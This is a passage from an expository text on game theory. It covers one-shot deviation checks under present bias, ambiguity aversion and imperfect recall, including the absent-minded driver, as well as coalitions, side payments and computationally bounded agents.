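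Under her protocol, Ann does not start, and if she has started, she stops. At date 1, finishing would lower her payoff from 0 to −1. At date 0, starting and then returning to the protocol would lower her payoff by 1. The protocol therefore passes both checks, yet at date 0 Ann would rather start and finish than follow it.

The proof that undoes the last departure fails because Ann values that departure differently at the two dates. Replacing "finish" with "stop" raises her payoff by 1 judged at date 1, but lowers it by 1.5 judged at date 0. Endless deviations can't be the cause, because the game has only two decisions.

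A protocol that passes the one-shot check is still an equilibrium of a game in which Ann at each date is a separate player, which is how Ray suggests modelling changing tastes. Battigalli goes further and treats one-step optimality as the basic notion of rational planning, "a kind of 'intra-personal equilibrium'". On this view, the agreement between one-step and full optimality is a special property of agents with time-consistent preferences. Ann can act on her date-0 preference only if she can bind herself. If she can commit to a penalty of more than 1 for stopping at date 1, she will finish, and starting becomes worthwhile.

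*Repeated games with general discounting* (Obara and Park, 2017) extends this approach to repeated games. It defines an *agent subgame perfect equilibrium* as any profile that passes every one-shot check. In the donation game, the Grim Strategy meets this condition if δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2β). The threshold rises from 1/3 at β = 1 to 1/2 at β = 1/2.

Present bias can also make an agent postpone cooperation forever. Let β = δ = 1/2, and suppose Bob withholds in round 0 and then copies Ann's last action. If Ann helps today, she loses 1 and gains 3βδ = 0.75, so "never help" passes every one-shot check. But today she values the gain from helping in any later round at 3δ = 1.5 times the loss. She would therefore like to withhold now and help from tomorrow on, but tomorrow she will want to postpone again.

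A different profile can produce the same play without this conflict. If Bob always withholds, both still withhold in every round, but Ann has no better plan at any date. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, in *Repeated Games with Present-Biased Preferences*, find that this is true in general when actions are observable. Equilibrium among selves and subgame perfection allow different profiles but the same paths and payoffs. The one-shot check therefore shows which courses of play are possible, but not whether a particular protocol is an agent's best plan at the start.

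Ambiguity aversion causes the same kind of reversal. Suppose an agent doesn't know some probabilities and judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff across all the values it considers possible. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can take 0.5 or enter a bet on one ball drawn from the urn. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right.

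Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while a plan to bet on red may win with probability only 1/3. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, black may have probability 0 and red has at least 1/3, so the agent prefers red. The protocol "take 0.5, and bet on red after entering" therefore passes both checks, although entering and betting on black is worth 2/3. Battigalli's equivalence result excludes such cases because it assumes that agents maximise expected payoffs under a single conjecture.

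### Forgetting earlier decisions

Suppose an agent has stable preferences but a poor memory. It chooses A or B twice and cannot tell the two decision points apart. It earns 1 for choosing A twice, 2 for choosing B twice and 0 otherwise. Its protocol is "always A". Changing the action at only one decision point lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so the protocol passes a check that tests each decision point separately, even though "always B" would earn 2.

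The check fails because it considers a deviation that the agent cannot plan. If a deviation must change the action at every node of an information set, as in games with private information, the check compares 1 with 2 and rejects the protocol.

This repair is not always enough. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an agent that knows it is making its second decision but has forgotten its first. With the payoffs above, the two decisions now belong to different information sets. Changing either one alone yields 0, so "always A" passes the check at both. If the agent remembered its first choice, a separate check at the history after B would show that choosing B again gains 2. The forgetful agent cannot distinguish that history from the one after A. Under its protocol, it is correctly certain that it chose A, so stricter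 rules for beliefs would not help.

A computer that restarts without its log may be in this position. An organisation may be too, in an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein take from a 1957 paper by Isbell. Its members share a goal and act at different times, but cannot tell each other everything they know. Each member may be right to follow a bad convention as long as the others follow it.

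### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one.

A driver who never exits gets 1, and one who always exits gets 0. Randomising can do better. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

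Now the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. Counting both visits, the chance of being at the first exit now is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose the driver can choose a new p for this exit and any later one. The expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. Changing to this value appears to raise the payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, although the driver has learned nothing that the original plan did not anticipate.

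Suppose instead that the driver can change only the present action and will follow the original plan at any later exit. Exiting now yields 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent, so the original plan passes.

| What the driver can change at an exit | Exit probability that survives reconsideration | Payoff from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the present action | 1/3 | 1.33 |
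| The rule for this exit and any later one | 5/9 | 1.19 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that only the first row makes sense, since a driver at one exit cannot determine what happens at the other. They hold that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. Itzhak Gilboa reaches the same exit probability by replacing the driver with two independent agents, either of whom may come first. Replying to these papers in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's version changes the problem, because one agent can always exit while the other always continues, for an expected payoff of 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve. They also see no reason why a driver who changes the rule now should expect to act differently in identical circumstances later. They consider both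 rows reasonable and neither universally valid.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes the check of the present action alone, but that check also accepts "always A". The check of the whole rule rejects "always A" when the agent cannot tell its decisions apart, but it also rejects the driver's best plan. When a protocol's agents forget, it is safer to compare complete rules by their payoffs from the start.

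### Deviations by several agents together

Subgame perfection considers only one agent's incentives at a time, even after several agents have deviated. Suppose a protocol forbids Ann and Bob to do each other favours. In round 0, Bob can break the protocol with a favour that raises Ann's payoff by 2 and lowers his own by 1. In round 1, Ann can return the favour, raising Bob's payoff by 2 and lowering her own by 1. At δ = 0.9, with payoffs not scaled by 1 − δ, the two favours together are worth 1.1 to Ann and 0.8 to Bob, but neither favour alone benefits both.

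The telescoping identity still holds for both Ann and Bob. Each gains overall, so each must benefit from at least one step. But these can be different steps, so a check for single joint deviations that benefit every member may find nothing.

Whether this is a real threat depends on what the members can commit to. After round 0, Ann already has her 2 and would lose 1 by returning the favour. If nothing binds her, Bob should expect her to refuse. Ali and Liu (2019) use this reasoning in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* to define a *perfect coalitional equilibrium* as a profile in which, after every history, no group has a joint one-shot deviation that benefits all its members. The ban on favours can meet this definition, but it fails under Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium and Rubinstein's strong perfect equilibrium, two older concepts that let a coalition commit to a plan for the whole game.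 A designer who claims that a protocol resists coalitions therefore has to say whether the members could bind each other, for example by contract.

In the donation game, the Grim Strategy fails even the one-shot version at every discount factor, because once the punishment has begun, Ann and Bob can gain 2(1 − δ) each by both helping for one round, even if they withhold forever afterwards. A strategy that ends the punishment after one round of amends passes whenever δ ≥ 1/3. Bob gets more while Ann makes amends than he would from mutual help, so he has no reason to join her in calling off the punishment. A longer joint plan can't benefit both of them either, because any plan that gives Bob more gives Ann less.

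Ali and Liu apply the same idea generally. A coalition needs the consent of all its members, so making one of them unwilling is enough to deter it. Each possible coalition has a designated scapegoat, whom the others punish as if it had deviated alone. If agents are patient and no two of them have payoffs that always move together, such schemes can support any feasible payoffs above the agents' individual security levels. Ali and Liu's later note, *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026), adapts Abreu's test with one punishment path per agent. For each joint one-shot deviation, at least one member must not gain if its own punishment path follows.

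Scapegoats don't work against agents whose interests coincide completely. If Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff, any step that benefits one benefits the other, so the one-shot argument applies to the pair as if it were a single agent. Suppose both get 1 if they choose the first of two actions together and 0 otherwise. Always choosing the second action is subgame perfect because neither can gain by deviating alone, but both would gain by switching to the first action together. Every perfect coalitional equilibrium of this game gives each of them 1.

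Benso conjectures that a network would need to be much denser to withstand k deviators at once, with k disjoint cycles through every pair of agents. How to define equilibrium against coalitions in networks, and whether coalition members share what they know, are open questions.

### Side payments

Payments between members can make the one-shot check conclusive again. In the example with favours, suppose Ann pays Bob 1.5 in round 0. The first step then gives each of them 0.5, so the check detects it.

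This works in general because, if the members share a discount factor, their total payoff behaves like the payoff of a single agent. If a joint plan benefits every member, it raises their total, so by the telescoping identity at least one joint step must raise the total. The members can then divide the gain from that step so that each benefits.

The argument works only if payments reach the recipient in full. If half of every payment were lost, Ann would have to pay Bob more than 2 to compensate him for his cost of 1, and that is more than she gains. The payments must also be secret, or the protocol can choose its scapegoat based on who paid whom.

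Ali and Liu illustrate this with a firm that can buy everything it needs from either of two suppliers, for a surplus of 10 per round. In the stage game, competition between the suppliers gives the firm all 10. Suppose δ = 2/3 and a protocol gives the firm 4 and each supplier 3. If the firm and one supplier make a separate deal under which the firm keeps at least 4 in that round, everyone reverts permanently to the competitive outcome. If the firm keeps less than 4, play continues as if the deal had not happened.

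With public payments, no deal attracts both partners. If the firm keeps at least 4, the supplier gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, which is worth 6/3 = 2 instead of 3. If the firm keeps less than 4, it loses money today and gains nothing later.

If payments are secret, the protocol can react only to the existence of a deal. If any deal triggers the competitive outcome, the firm can give the supplier the entire 10 in the first round and collect 10 in every later round. Both gain, since the payment is worth 3.33 to the supplier and the later rounds are worth 6.67 to the firm. Ali and Liu prove that no other protocol based on public information avoids this problem, so the suppliers end up with nothing.

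### Agents with limited computing power

Some deviations would be profitable but are too hard to compute. Cryptographic protocols rely on this, because an agent with unlimited computing power could break their encryption. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) therefore considers only deviations that a *polynomial-time* machine can carry out. Such a machine is a program that may use random numbers and memory, and its running time in each round is at most a polynomial in the size of the game and the round number.

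A polynomial-time limit is meaningless for a single game of fixed size, so the definition uses a sequence of games, one for each size n, with a profile for each. The profiles form an ε-equilibrium if, for every agent and every polynomial-time machine M it could switch to, there is a size n₀ such that switching gains the agent at most ε(n) in every game of size n ≥ n₀. The threshold n₀ may depend on M. The subgame perfect version requires this after every history and for all contents of the agents' memories, so it does not depend on what agents believe about each other's memories.

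Earlier work by Borgs and colleagues suggested that computing even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is intractable. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable when agents have memory and can use encryption. Their agents repeat a fixed sequence of actions. If one deviates, the others use their own actions to send encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number, from which they compute a coordinated punishment that the offender cannot predict. With payoffs scaled so that each agent's security level is 0, a polynomial-time offender can expect only a *negligible* payoff during the punishment, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power as n grows.

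Gains that are negligible in every fixed round can add up to a total that is not negligible. Suppose a deviation gains 1 in round n of the game of size n, and nothing in any other round. In any fixed round t, its gain is 0 in every game larger than t, so it is negligible. Yet the undiscounted total is 1 at every size. Checking one fixed round at a time misses this because the size beyond which the gain is 0 depends on the round.

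A sound argument needs a single negligible function ν(n) that bounds the one-shot gains in all rounds at once. The bound ε/(1 − δ) then limits the total gain to ν(n)/(1 − δ), which is still negligible if 1/(1 − δ) grows no faster than a power of n. Halpern and colleagues therefore bound the payoff of a player who deviates in round t(n), where the round can change with the size of the game. They also cut off play after n/(1 − δ) rounds, since later rounds have a total weight of at most e⁻ⁿ. With n = 100 and δ = 0.99, play stops after 10,000 rounds, and the omitted rounds have a total weight below 10⁻⁴³.

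The agent may have no best reply, because for any polynomial-time machine, a slightly slower one may do better. So instead of comparing the protocol with a best reply, as is usual, the proof shows that it is enough to consider *well-behaved* machines. Such a machine either complies until the cut-off or, after its first deviation, deviates again whenever the others finish punishing and return to the fixed sequence.

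Halpern and colleagues turn an arbitrary machine into a well-behaved one by finding the first time it complies after an earlier punishment. The others' future play is the same as when it first deviated, so the new machine can restore its memory from that moment and deviate again. If this does worse, the original machine must do better from some later history, and the new machine can start from the memory it would have had there. These changes add departures to the deviation, unlike the one-shot theorem, which removes them. Repeating the changes never lowers the payoff. This step would be easy in ordinary game theory, but here they also have to show that the final machine is not much larger or slower than the original.

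A well-behaved offender is easy to analyse because its play repeats in cycles. Suppose the others take 100 rounds to agree on their secret and then punish the offender for 50,000 rounds. If the offender earns at most 5 per round during the first 100, its average over the cycle is at most about 500/50,100, or 0.01. It would average about 0 or more by complying, so deviating gains it at most about 0.01 per round.

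Deviations during a punishment need a separate argument. Once the agents have published their encryption keys, there is a machine with the matching secret keys built in, which can predict the whole punishment and make a non-negligible gain after that history. Halpern and colleagues therefore have the agents choose new keys for every punishment, and they assume the agents are so patient that a single punishment has little weight. In the example, where payoffs vary by at most 10, the discount factor must be within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to keep the gain from one predicted punishment below 0.01.
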